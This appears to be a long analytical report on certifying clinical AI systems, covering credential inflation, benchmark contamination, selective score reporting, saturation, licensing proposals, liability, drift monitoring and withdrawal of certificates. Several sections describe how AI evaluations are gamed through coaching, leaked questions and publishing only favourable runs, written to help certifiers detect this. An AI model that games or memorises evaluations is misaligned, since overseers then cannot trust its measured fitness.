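*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how a degree could help employers even if it taught nothing useful. Employers can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. Suppose less productive workers produce 1 unit and more productive ones produce 2. Getting an amount of education y takes money, time and effort worth y for the less productive worker, but only y/2 for the more productive one. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

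The less productive worker does better without the credential if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive worker does better with it if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. Everyone with the credential then produces 2, so employers find that their rule works and keep it.

This depends entirely on the difference in cost. If education cost both groups y/2, everyone would get the credential, and employers would learn nothing from it. Raising the requirement y* from 1.1 to 1.9 leaves employers sorting applicants the same way, but cuts the more productive workers' pay after costs from 1.45 to 1.05. If each group makes up half the workforce, even 1.45 is less than the 1.5 that employers would pay everyone if no credential existed.

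Similarly, a certifier learns from an AI exam only if an unfit system is much less likely than a fit one to pass, or if its developer must spend much more to get it through. Coaching a system for the exam reduces these differences, and it is a good investment because the developer pays for it once and can then sell the system to every clinic in the country.

### Degrees and the jobs that ask for them

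In *The Credential Society*, Collins (1979) argued that American jobs had come to require more qualifications because more people held them, rather than because the work had become harder. By the 1960s nearly everyone finished high school and about half of young people went to college, so a diploma no longer guaranteed a respectable job and a degree no longer guaranteed an elite one. He argued that people learn most job skills at work, and warned that manual labourers might one day need four years of college.

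Later evidence comes from *Dismissed by Degrees* (Fuller and Raman, 2017), which analysed more than 26 million job advertisements. In 2015, employers asked for a college degree in 67% of advertisements for production supervisors, but only 16% of the people doing the job had one. Fuller and Raman estimated that more than 6 million jobs were at risk of the same inflation.

The gap alone doesn't prove Collins right, because some of those supervisors started decades earlier and the job may have become harder since. Fuller and Raman's survey of 600 business and personnel leaders is stronger evidence. Most employers paid graduates 11% to 30% more, yet many said that experienced non-graduates did equally or nearly as well on measures such as productivity and how much oversight they needed. These are employers' impressions, though, and Fuller and Raman name fast-changing work as one cause of the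 rising requirements.

Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, argue that the work did change. They found that employers' skill requirements rose more in American cities that the Great Recession hit hard than in other cities. Requirements rose within occupations, and the people employed had higher skills too. The higher requirements lasted until at least the end of 2015, whereas one would expect employers to relax them as the economy recovered if they had only been taking advantage of unemployed graduates. Requirements also rose most where firms were investing more in equipment. A habit of asking for more could explain why the requirements lasted, but it explains the link with investment less easily.

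Both accounts are probably right about some jobs. Employers who drop a degree requirement offer a partial test: if the degree was unnecessary, they should then hire many more non-graduates. Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024), in *Skills-Based Hiring*, followed 11,300 roles at large firms that had dropped the requirement. The share of hires without a degree rose by only about 3.5 percentage points. They estimate that, across the economy, this gave 97,000 more non-graduates a job each year, out of 77 million hires. About 45% of the firms changed their advertisements but not their hiring, and another 18% hired more non-graduates at first but then went back to their old pattern.

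State governments show a similar gap between advertisements and hiring. *Tearing the Paper Ceiling* (Heck, Corcoran de Castillo and colleagues, 2024) estimates that degree requirements fell by 2.5 percentage points for each year a state's commitment to remove them had been in force. But ABC 17 News reported that in Colorado, non-graduates made up 25% of hires in the affected job classes in 2024, about the same as the year before.

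These results show that hiring managers can keep using a credential as a shortcut after the formal requirement has gone, though not whether the jobs needed a degree. Hospitals might likewise keep asking for an AI certificate long after they had stopped learning much from it.

### Three reasons AI scores rise

AI exam scores can rise because systems have become better at the job, because developers have trained them for the test, or because the training data contained the questions.

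Real improvement should also appear on tests that developers had little reason to prepare for. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' results on nine benchmarks that leading labs report scores for with their results on ten that the labs don't report. If labs were tuning their models to the reported benchmarks, or reporting only their best results, the models should have looked more capable on those nine. It found no statistically significant evidence of this. This is consistent with much of the progress being real, but a comparison of only nineteen benchmarks could easily miss a moderate effect.

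Training aimed at a test produces a large gain on that test and little elsewhere. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* using data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. They trained several versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from the site. Raising that share from zero to 70% lifted the model's win rate on a closely related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. To detect this pattern, a certifier can check whether a system that improved on the exam also improved on the work sample.

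*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. (It is unrelated to a contaminated criterion, which is a fault in the measure of job performance.) The usual check is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. *LiveMedBench* (Yan and Li, 2026) made this comparison using real clinical cases collected weekly, and 84% of 38 models scored lower on the later cases. On a similar test, *LiveClin* (2026), GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on older cases and nearly 10 percentage points lower on cases published after its cutoff.

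Contamination may not account for the whole drop, because the later cases could be harder or depend on newer medical knowledge. A certifier can partly check this by giving the same cases to a model with a later training cutoff. If that model's score drops too, the later cases are probably harder. The comparison also needs many questions. For a system that scores about 80%, the margin of error on the difference between 100 old questions and 100 new ones is 11 percentage points, so a 10-point drop could be due to chance. With 500 of each, the margin is 5 points.

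More direct evidence comes from getting a model to recite the answers. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix real problems in open-source software. It had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's ID. These results prove that the models had seen the material, but they don't show how much it raised their scores.

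### Choosing which scores to publish

A public ranking can also mislead if developers decide which results to reveal. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Luck alone inflates the result when a developer keeps only the best of many scores. The researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error on each score was about 20 points (two standard errors), so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true level on average. Two slightly different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, but anyone could repeat the experiment with identical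 copies.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A buyer who read all the scores together would not have been seeing the results of any single model.

*GardenBench* (October 2026) notes that companies can still publish only the benchmarks on which a model does well, and that outside researchers have measured lower scores than developers reported. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls such cases warning signals, but concedes that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

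### How quickly tests wear out

Researchers call a benchmark *saturated* when the best models score close to the maximum and the differences between their scores are too small to distinguish from chance. Two tests of professional software work quickly became saturated.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. In the final six months, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had serious flaws, such as rejecting correct solutions. These 82 tasks are 16% of the whole set, so the practical ceiling was about 84%, which left little room for improvement. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its written reasoning used what it had memorized about the software's later history.

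OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. By that estimate, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken tasks, which is possible because some tests accept incomplete work.

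Nobody seems to have published such a dated history for a clinical or legal exam, but the best score on GDPval's professional tasks rose by more than half in about four months.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and classed 29 as highly saturated. That count depends on how the margin of error is calculated. To keep very large tests from dominating, the researchers treat each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. If the top model scores 96% on a 500-question test and the fifth scores 94%, their saturation index, which runs from 0 to 1, is .91, or "very high". With all 500 questions counted, it is .12, or "low". When the researchers counted every question in the real benchmarks, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though their order hardly changed. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy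 than the count of highly saturated benchmarks.

### The effect on a pass

Suppose that 30% of the systems applying for a certificate are fit, and that 95% of fit systems pass the exam. The chance that a system that passes is fit is

(.30 × .95) / (.30 × .95 + .70 × u)

where u is the share of unfit systems that pass.

| Unfit systems that pass | All systems that pass | Chance that a system that passes is fit |
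|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 80% |
| 30% | 50% | 58% |
| 60% | 71% | 40% |
| 95% | 95% | 30% |

In the last row the exam is useless, because the chance of fitness is the same as before anyone took it.

A certifier cannot tell from the overall pass rate alone why it has risen. The rate goes from 36% to 71% if coaching and leaked questions raise u, the share of unfit systems that pass, from 10% to 60%. It also reaches 71% if u stays at 10% and the share of systems that are fit grows from 30% to 71%. A system that passes is 40% likely to be fit in the first case and 96% likely in the second. To tell the two cases apart, the certifier needs other evidence, such as whether serious errors in the work sample and probation have also fallen.

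### When everyone should pass

The analogy with degrees is weakest on scarcity. A degree helps its holder partly because other applicants don't have one, so it loses value as more of them get one. A certificate can instead be based on an absolute standard. If every system on the market renewed prescriptions as safely as a competent clinician, all of them should pass, and none would be worse off because the others had passed. Akhtar and colleagues similarly argue that benchmark saturation is good news if the test was valid and the models have mastered the task.

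When five systems are all certified, the certificate no longer helps a clinic choose among them. The clinic could compare their error rates on its own patients, but it might also ask for a second certificate or a higher exam score, as employers did with degrees. Developers would then compete for scores that make no difference to patients.

### When requirements pile up

A certifier worried about inflation may add more tests. The risk, seen in human licensing, is that stricter requirements benefit people already in a trade by limiting competition. Collins observed that skilled trades, building contractors and estate agents kept making their licensing programmes more restrictive, usually by requiring their own formal training.

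Some of these barriers are set by law. FREOPP's *How State Governments Can Fight Degree Inflation* notes that state licensing rules for certain occupations include minimum degree requirements that private employers cannot waive. Nursing is a licensed profession, and 73% of registered nurses now have a bachelor's degree, up from 46% in 1990, according to AEI's summary under the same title. These figures do not show how much of the rise came from licensing, employers' preferences or more demanding work.

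Evidence on whether a requirement protects the public is more useful than the number of people who meet it. Rozema's study of lawyers who had qualified without a bar exam suggests that dropping the exam did modest harm to the public. The exam also keeps out some people who would have practised well, and they don't appear in discipline records.

For AI, fixed testing costs would favour large companies. Putting one system through all three stages takes about 114 hours of physician time. At an assumed $150 an hour, that costs $17,100, or less than a cent per request for a large company whose system handles 2 million requests. For a small developer with 2,000 requests, it is $8.55 per request, more than twice the $4 that Doctronic charges for a renewal. If a state, an insurer and a hospital network each required their own version of the tests, the cost would triple for both companies, but only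 the small one might have to give up.

Established developers and the professions that AI might replace both have reasons to ask for more requirements. Their safety arguments may still be correct, as some of the objections to Utah's pilot were. For each requirement, the certifier should estimate how many unfit systems it stops that the others would miss, and drop it if the number is close to zero.

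### Remedies and what they cost

A certifier can measure how far its exam has weakened by giving it to systems known to be unfit, such as versions withdrawn after serious errors or weak models that the certifier has coached for the exam. Even a sample of 20 could be enough. If 12 passed, the true pass rate among unfit systems would probably lie between 39% and 78%, which rules out 10%. Finding or building these systems takes work, and coached models may not resemble the unfit systems that developers submit.

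**Secret and rotating questions** prevent a developer from training on the exact exam, but not from training on similar questions. In the study of 60 benchmarks, private tests were no less saturated than public ones, though only four tests were private. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI could audit the flawed software tasks because it could read them, but outsiders cannot read a secret exam, so the certifier would have to pay independent reviewers to check it.

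New questions are expensive too. If a physician needs an hour to write each one and three others need ten minutes each to check it, a 200-question exam takes 300 hours. Testing all the candidates on the same day would spread that cost among them, but developers would have to wait for the next sitting. *LiveClin* reports that a team of people and AI models wrote harder questions at lower cost than people working alone. A certifier using such a team would have to make sure that the questions didn't favour the model that helped write them.

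**Limits on attempts** matter because an unfit system may pass by luck if it can retake the exam many times. If it has a 10% chance each time, independently, its chance of passing at least once in nine attempts is 1 − .90<sup>9</sup> ≈ 61%. Even without coaching or leaks, retakes can therefore make the strict exam in the table as easy for unfit systems to pass as the weak one. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to a small number of private versions at a time, for example three. A certifier would have to count attempts per developer, because a company could otherwise rename a system and start again. Limits would also delay fit systems that fail by bad luck, and patients would have to wait for them.

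Independently paid examiners have less reason to please the candidate. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that benchmark designers may, intentionally or not, choose examples that favour particular models. Developers could pay a fixed fee into a common fund, and the certifier could assign the examiners and pay them the same amount whatever the result. This would cost more than letting companies grade themselves, and many qualified people already work for AI developers. Nobody seems to have measured how much independent pay changes the results of AI tests.

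**Giving the later stages more weight** limits the damage when an exam gets worse at screening out unfit systems. If the exam in the three-stage example passed 95% of unfit systems instead of 60%, the share of certified systems that are fit would drop only from 98% to 97%, but 133 unfit systems would reach real patients during probation instead of 84. If developers also learned to prepare for the work sample, so that it passed 60% of unfit systems instead of 20%, that number would rise to 399 and the fit share would fall to 92%. The certifier should therefore keep replacing the work sample's cases as well, using recent requests from services that the candidate's developer does not run.

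## Issuing, renewing and withdrawing the certificate

Someone has to issue the certificate, pay for the tests, compensate patients when the system harms them, and withdraw the certificate if the system gets worse. No American body seems to have all these responsibilities for clinical AI yet, but physicians, a think tank and the FDA have each offered ideas.

### Proposals to license clinical AI

In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed the approach Bressman and his co-authors had proposed five months earlier, and filled in many of the details. Bergman described to Penn LDI how it would work for an AI system in a rural clinic that has lost its physicians. The system would first have to match the median score of recent human candidates on all three parts of the medical licensing exam and on any relevant specialty exam. It would then treat a set number of patients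 while clinicians reviewed the cases. Its licence would cover a defined scope in that clinic and expire after a year or two.

The exam would screen out almost no systems, because leading models already get nearly perfect scores. The supervised period would therefore have to screen out most unfit systems, but the proposal requires only "adequate performance" there. It also includes no work sample between the exam and supervised work with patients. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, leaving out the work sample would expose patients to 420 unfit systems instead of 84.

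Bergman and colleagues want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by fees from developers, in the federal health department. States would have to accept its certificates but would still regulate scope of practice and supervision.

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, would have states license the companies that run AI clinical services. New licences would normally be provisional for two years. During that time, the state could cap the number of patients or require physicians to review a set number of cases. The company would get a full licence if its system performed at least as well as human benchmarks.

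The bill's licensing section doesn't specify any exam or work sample that a system must pass before it treats patients. If the state takes more than 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 days with a full ethics review, the company can automatically get a provisional licence by swearing that it meets the minimum requirements. That licence lasts up to 90 days, so a backlog of applications could let an unexamined system treat patients.

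The bill also makes it hard to raise standards. Any general rule or benchmark that materially restricts these services needs six votes on a nine-member board. Four members are licensed clinicians and one represents the public, so those five could not pass a stricter benchmark alone. The six-vote requirement is meant to stop professions from restricting services to protect their incomes, which is a real risk. But exams become less useful over time, and a certifier that needs a two-thirds vote to adopt a harder one may have to keep using an outdated exam.

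The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills with state legislators and businesses, has posted a *Clinical AI Services Act* with nearly the same text. The Act is a member's draft and becomes ALEC policy only if ALEC's legislators approve it.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's August 2026 paper describes testing in more detail than the other documents, but it isn't a proposal. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

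The paper ranks risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four positions:

- information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a patient's risk of heart disease
- information that does, such as strongly worded advice to seek emergency care
- action under a clinician's supervision
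- fully autonomous action

The second axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives some of the FDA paper's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on adjusting insulin ranks high even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make it less directive.

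The grid doesn't determine how much evidence a product needs. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't specify which tests apply to which regions of the grid. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around those boundaries rather than the risks. A certifier could avoid this by using the earlier break-even formula, H/(B + H), in which the required probability of fitness rises smoothly with the possible harm.

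Testing would start with benchmarks, drawn from ten elements according to the product's use and risk.

| Element | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| **Safety** | |
| Recognising danger | Whether it refers too few or too many people for urgent care, and how quickly |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to tricks and gradual changes of subject, without refusing proper requests |
| Knowing its limits | False confidence where evidence is disputed or out of date |
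| **Clinical proficiency** | |
| Knowledge | Guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, and whether it settles on a diagnosis too early |
| Calculation | Doses for weight and kidney function, unit conversions, impossible values |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, undue pressure on patients |
| **Generalisability** | |
| Consistency | Repeated runs, rewording, long conversations |
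| Groups of patients | Differences by demographics, dialect, accent and literacy |
| **Acting with tools** | |
| Agentic skills | Noticing when a tool fails, and asking a person before an irreversible step |

Companies would test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, not just the underlying model. Graders, including AI models, would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. These tests cover much more than a knowledge exam does. For example, a system that never asks about ibuprofen could fail on gathering information.

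The second step is clinical confirmation, which can take five forms, in increasing order of rigour and of patients' exposure:

1. Run the system on past patients' data.
2. Run it alongside real care and record its answers without using them.
3. Have actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its work on real cases.
5. Run a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

The first is a work sample, and the second is the opening stage of supervised probation. Not every product would need a prospective study. Where there is no single correct answer, the paper suggests comparing the system with either a panel's consensus or a median clinician. The earlier harm scores showed that this choice could decide whether a system passes.

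### Less evidence before approval, more monitoring after it

The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a product in return for more monitoring once patients are using it. Independent clinicians could review samples of the product's work, and the company could rerun the benchmarks periodically.

Innolitics strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before approval covers only one version and one set of patients, and can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Monitoring, it argues, can catch failures nobody predicted. Innolitics sells its services to such companies, but its point about versions is sound.

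Relaxing the tests before approval in exchange for monitoring afterwards works only if someone does the monitoring, and industry groups have resisted general rules for it. When the FDA asked about monitoring in 2025, the device makers' association AdvaMed warned against "duplicative or prescriptive" requirements, as Healthcare Dive reported. Hospitals asked the agency to concentrate on higher-risk devices and address resource shortages, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) has told the FDA that few established protocols exist for deciding who should monitor these tools or how. If the FDA relaxed the tests and these groups also got lighter monitoring, both protections for patients would be weaker.

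A certifier could do without the work sample for acne creams, where most mistakes are reversible, but should keep it for blood thinners, since it puts no patient at risk. In both cases, permission to act alone should lapse automatically if the monitoring data stop arriving.

### Comments on the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The Chamber of Commerce objected to a general "competency" and asked for tests of the specific tasks a product will do. The Chamber is right that a test of broad competence is weak evidence of how well a product will do one job. But the FDA's approach already starts from the product's intended use, so their positions may be closer than the Chamber suggests.

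ATA Action, which lobbies for telemedicine, asked the FDA to compare AI with the care patients would realistically get, which it argues may be a wait of several months or no care at all (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). As in Utah, that comparison doesn't suit patients who already have a doctor.

Comments closed on 19 October, and the FDA does not seem to have announced a next step. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. The agency published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and key guidance took years longer. But in 2020 it was approving companies' plans for future software changes, so its decisions on individual products may set the rules before a formal policy does.

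### Who would examine, pay and be liable

| | Bergman and colleagues | Cicero Institute | FDA paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A new federal office | The director of a state licensing division | The FDA, for each product |
| Tests before patients are at risk | Human exams | None named in the licensing section | Benchmarks, and some forms of clinical confirmation |
| Who pays | Developers, through fees | Applicants, after any initial state funding | The manufacturer, for its own tests |
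| Who is responsible | The institution that uses the system has a large share | The licensed company | The manufacturer must show that the product is safe |

Critics object that responsibility is unclear. RAPS reported that members of an FDA advisory panel disagreed in 2024 about whether the agency, manufacturers or health systems were responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare providers have since asked the FDA to hold developers responsible, because developers are best placed to evaluate their products. The AMA, the largest American doctors' association, wants limits on physicians' liability for AI errors.

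A certificate can settle much of this in advance by assigning responsibility for each kind of failure to whoever could have prevented it. The company would be responsible for a misread label, the clinic for having no physician available to take over difficult cases, and a physician for overriding a sound recommendation. An injured patient can't be expected to work out which part failed, so the certificate holder should compensate the patient first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

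The holder also needs far more insurance than a doctor. A common American malpractice policy pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. If a system handles 2 million requests a year and a fault injures a patient in one of every 10,000, the 200 claims would total $100 million at $500,000 each. The Cicero bill calls for "malpractice equivalency", which would be far too little if it means an ordinary doctor's policy. The bill would also cap damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period. Such caps are hardest on people with no earnings to lose, including many of the older patients who take blood thinners.

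A deeper objection is that a person's licence rests on duties that software cannot bear because it has no career to lose. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies to keep AI under physician oversight (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). One resolution also called for a study of licensing AI (Awesome Capital, *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI*, 2026).

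The Cicero bill addresses this objection by putting the duties on the company, which would owe patients a duty of loyalty, could not show them advertisements during care, and could lose its licence. This works only if the company has something to lose, and a start-up with one product and little money might close instead. A certifier should therefore require insurance that still covers past patients after a closure, and a named professional who, like Garfield's solicitors, has a career at stake. The objection is a good reason not to treat the software itself as the licence holder, but it doesn't count against testing it.

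Expertise is a problem for every body that might issue the certificate. Medical boards know prescribing but rarely test software, and the AI specialists who oversee Utah's pilots are not doctors. AdvaMed argued that the FDA already has the tools it needs for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology said the agency must update its procedures (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). A national certifier could afford both kinds of expert more easily than fifty state offices. It could also hire private laboratories to run the tests, as long as the certifier, rather than the developer, chose the laboratory.

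State schemes may conflict as well. Penn LDI counts more than 250 state bills that affect AI in health care, and Bressman expects the mix of differing state rules to grow while the FDA and Congress fail to act. The Cicero bill would let a company with a full licence in one state get one in another without a new provisional period, unless the first state's rules were materially less protective or the company was in trouble there. This would avoid repeated tests, but patients in the second state would depend on the first state's examiners.

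One argument for state involvement is that Utah has already produced some evidence about autonomous prescribing, while Congress has not set up a scheme. A sensible division would have one national body certify the product and let states and hospitals decide where it may work. Hospitals would still have to check it on their own patients. Bergman cites a widely used sepsis warning system, for which the vendor's good results did not guarantee good results elsewhere.

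### Which changes need new tests

A certified system needs a new certificate after any change that could alter its decisions. How much the certifier must retest depends on what changed.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New underlying model, or a new version of it | Exam, work sample, and probation from the first stage |
| New instructions, or new questions for patients | Critical exam questions, the affected part of the work sample, conversations with actors, and a period of approval before action |
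| New photo reader, pharmacy link or other tool | Work-sample cases that use it, including some with missing or wrong data |
| New drug, or new kind of legal claim | All three stages, for that drug or claim only |
| New group of patients or clients, or a new language | Work sample and probation with that group |
| Fewer physicians to take over cases | No new exam, but fewer requests until waiting times recover |

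Minor changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake on a screen, need only a quick run of saved cases to confirm that decisions stay the same. The company and the certifier can agree on such rules beforehand. The FDA calls this a *predetermined change control plan*. The company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one, and changes within the plan need no new application.

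The certifier should compare each version with the one it originally certified, as well as with the previous one. Suppose a company makes ten changes that each lower accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Comparing each version only with the previous one is unlikely to detect such a small loss, but together the changes lower accuracy by 3 points.

### How long a test result lasts

Evidence from medicine supports regular checks more clearly than it supports any particular form of renewal. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 evaluations of doctors' knowledge and quality of care. In just over half of them, doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure.

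American internists certified before 1990 hold their specialty certificates for life, while later ones must renew theirs, so researchers can compare the two groups. Gray and colleagues (2014), in *JAMA*, found that the renewal requirement made no clear difference to hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented, although patients' costs grew slightly more slowly. In the same issue, Hayes and colleagues (2014) compared 105 internists at four veterans' medical centres and found no significant difference between the groups on ten measures of care. These results don't show that checking doctors is useless, because the older doctors may have kept up without a requirement, or the exams may have tested the wrong things.

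Test scores can also become less informative with time. Hulin, Henry and Noon (1990) reviewed studies that measured performance repeatedly and found that a test's correlation with performance usually fell as more time passed after the test. Critics replied that many of the studies were of laboratory tasks or student grades. Doctors' exam scores were still related to patients' deaths about a decade later, so the decline isn't the same everywhere.

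A simple model shows how fast it could be. If a test's correlation with performance in the first year is r<sub>1</sub>, and performance in each year correlates at s with performance in the next, then in year t the test's validity is

r<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>1</sub> × s<sup>t − 1</sup>

With r<sub>1</sub> = .40 and s = .80, validity falls to .32 in the second year and about .20 in the fourth.

Software doesn't follow this curve. A model that nobody changes doesn't lose ability over time, but an update can make its old test results irrelevant. Testing after every change therefore matters more than a fixed expiry date. Yearly renewal is still useful, even for an unchanged system, because medicine changes. The certifier can use it to add new drug warnings to the exam, replace old work-sample cases and check whether the comparator has improved.

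### Detecting drift

*Drift* is a gradual change in a system's performance or in the cases it receives. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on what should trigger a reassessment.

Random audits measure errors directly, but they are slow to detect a rise in the error rate. In the earlier example, a service makes 20 serious errors a month, and a 5% audit finds one of them on average. Suppose the certifier investigates whenever a month's audit finds four or more. If the error rate triples, the audit will find three a month on average, and the chance of finding four or more in any month is only about 35%. It will take nearly three months on average to trigger an investigation, and by then the system will have made about 170 serious errors.

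Changes in routine figures can give an earlier warning. In Utah's first results, Doctronic's system handed over 28% of cases. A service with that rate and 500 requests a week would average 140 handovers a week, with a standard deviation of 10. A fall to 110 would be three standard deviations below the average, and someone should find out why. The cause might be harmless, such as healthier patients that week. Steady figures don't prove that a system is safe, because it can hand over the right number of cases but the wrong ones.

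### When a vendor replaces the model

Most companies that build clinical products rent the underlying model from another company. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that these companies may not be able to see how the vendor trains, tests or updates the model. The following case uses invented numbers.

A vendor replaces the model behind a certified prescription service without telling anyone. Every night, the service runs 200 saved cases and compares its decisions with those on file, a safeguard Innolitics has advocated since 2024. With the certified model, about 4 of the 200 decisions differ by chance, and an alarm sounds if 12 or more differ. At that threshold, a false alarm would occur about once in three and a half years. The new model's decisions differ in 8% of cases, or 16 on average, so it has about an 88% chance of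 triggering the alarm on the first night.

The alarm shows only that something has changed, not that the new model is worse. The company switches back to the old model, which stays available for six months under its contract, and reports the change to the certifier. The new model then passes a new exam, and both models do the same work sample.

| Serious errors | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
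| 200 routine requests | 4 | 1 |
| 100 high-risk requests | 1 | 4 |
| **Estimated rate in ordinary work** | **2.0%** | **0.7%** |

The estimated rate uses the earlier weights, which count high-risk requests as 5% of all requests. Each model makes 5 serious errors and would pass the earlier test, which allowed 8 in 300. The new model looks much better on average, but it may be worse for patients on drugs such as apixaban. The two models made their high-risk errors in different files. With five of these errors in total, chance alone would produce a split of 4 to 1 or more uneven about 38% of the time.

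The certifier therefore tests both models on another 500 high-risk requests, which takes physicians about 83 hours to grade. The old model makes 5 serious errors and the new one makes 20, and again the two models make their errors in different files. If the models were equally prone to serious errors, a split this uneven would occur only about 4 times in 1,000. The graders find that the new model usually went wrong by accepting a patient's word that a blood test was fine.

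The certifier lets the new model start probation for routine drugs only. The old model keeps renewing prescriptions for high-risk drugs until the vendor withdraws that model, and physicians then take over those requests. If the company rewrites the instructions to fix the fault, the certifier must test the result on new files, because the company has already seen the current ones.

Probation now takes most of the time. Under the earlier points rule, the new model needs 190 clean cases in which its decisions are recorded but not used, then another 190 in which a physician approves each decision. It then needs about 1,900 in which its decisions are reviewed after it acts. At 100 requests a week, these 2,280 cases take about 23 weeks, even if the model makes no serious errors. If the vendor replaced its model every six months, the service would be in probation for about 23 of every 26 weeks.

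Larger services have less of a problem, because at 1,000 requests a week the same probation would take just over two weeks, plus the time needed to see whether patients came to harm. Small clinics that run the same version could pool their cases. A company could also skip some of the vendor's updates, or permanently require a physician's approval.

The FDA paper suggests a voluntary, confidential file that could help with such changes. A model's developer would tell the agency about the model's design, training data, known failures in health care, and commitments to announce updates. Companies that use the model could cite the file with permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing it would not authorise the model for any use, so each company would still have to prove its own product is safe. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information.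 A certifier can simply refuse to certify any product whose vendor won't promise notice of changes and continued access to the old version.

The Cicero bill requires companies to keep a record of every version for two years so that auditors can reconstruct a decision, but it exempts outside models that the company cannot access. This exemption weakens the requirement, because in many products the exempt model would be the one that produced the decision.

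### Suspending and withdrawing a certificate

A suspension can be partial. If the errors concern one drug, the certifier can remove that drug from the certificate. If the cause is unknown, it can require a physician to approve every decision again. The certifier should suspend the whole service after an unexplained death or near miss, as it would during probation. It should do the same if the company changes the model without reporting it or fails to send data. It should reserve permanent withdrawal for companies that conceal errors or whose systems fail again after a correction.

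The certifier needs the power to suspend a certificate before holding a hearing. A service that receives 2 million requests a year would handle about 330,000 during a 60-day wait for a hearing, while a single doctor might see a few hundred patients in that time. A prompt hearing after the suspension would still protect the company from a mistaken or politically motivated decision.

Suspension can also harm patients who depend on the service. If physicians had to take over those 330,000 requests at five minutes each, they would need about 27,000 hours, or around 80 physicians working full time for 60 days. A service should therefore have a fallback plan before it grows that large. The plan could include agreements with clinics, short emergency supplies from pharmacists where the law allows them, and a list of patients who cannot safely miss a dose.

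The certifier should publish a register listing each certified version, what it may do and whether its certificate is still valid. Pharmacies could check the register automatically before filling a prescription, so a suspension would take effect at every clinic on the same day, including any that had missed the notice.
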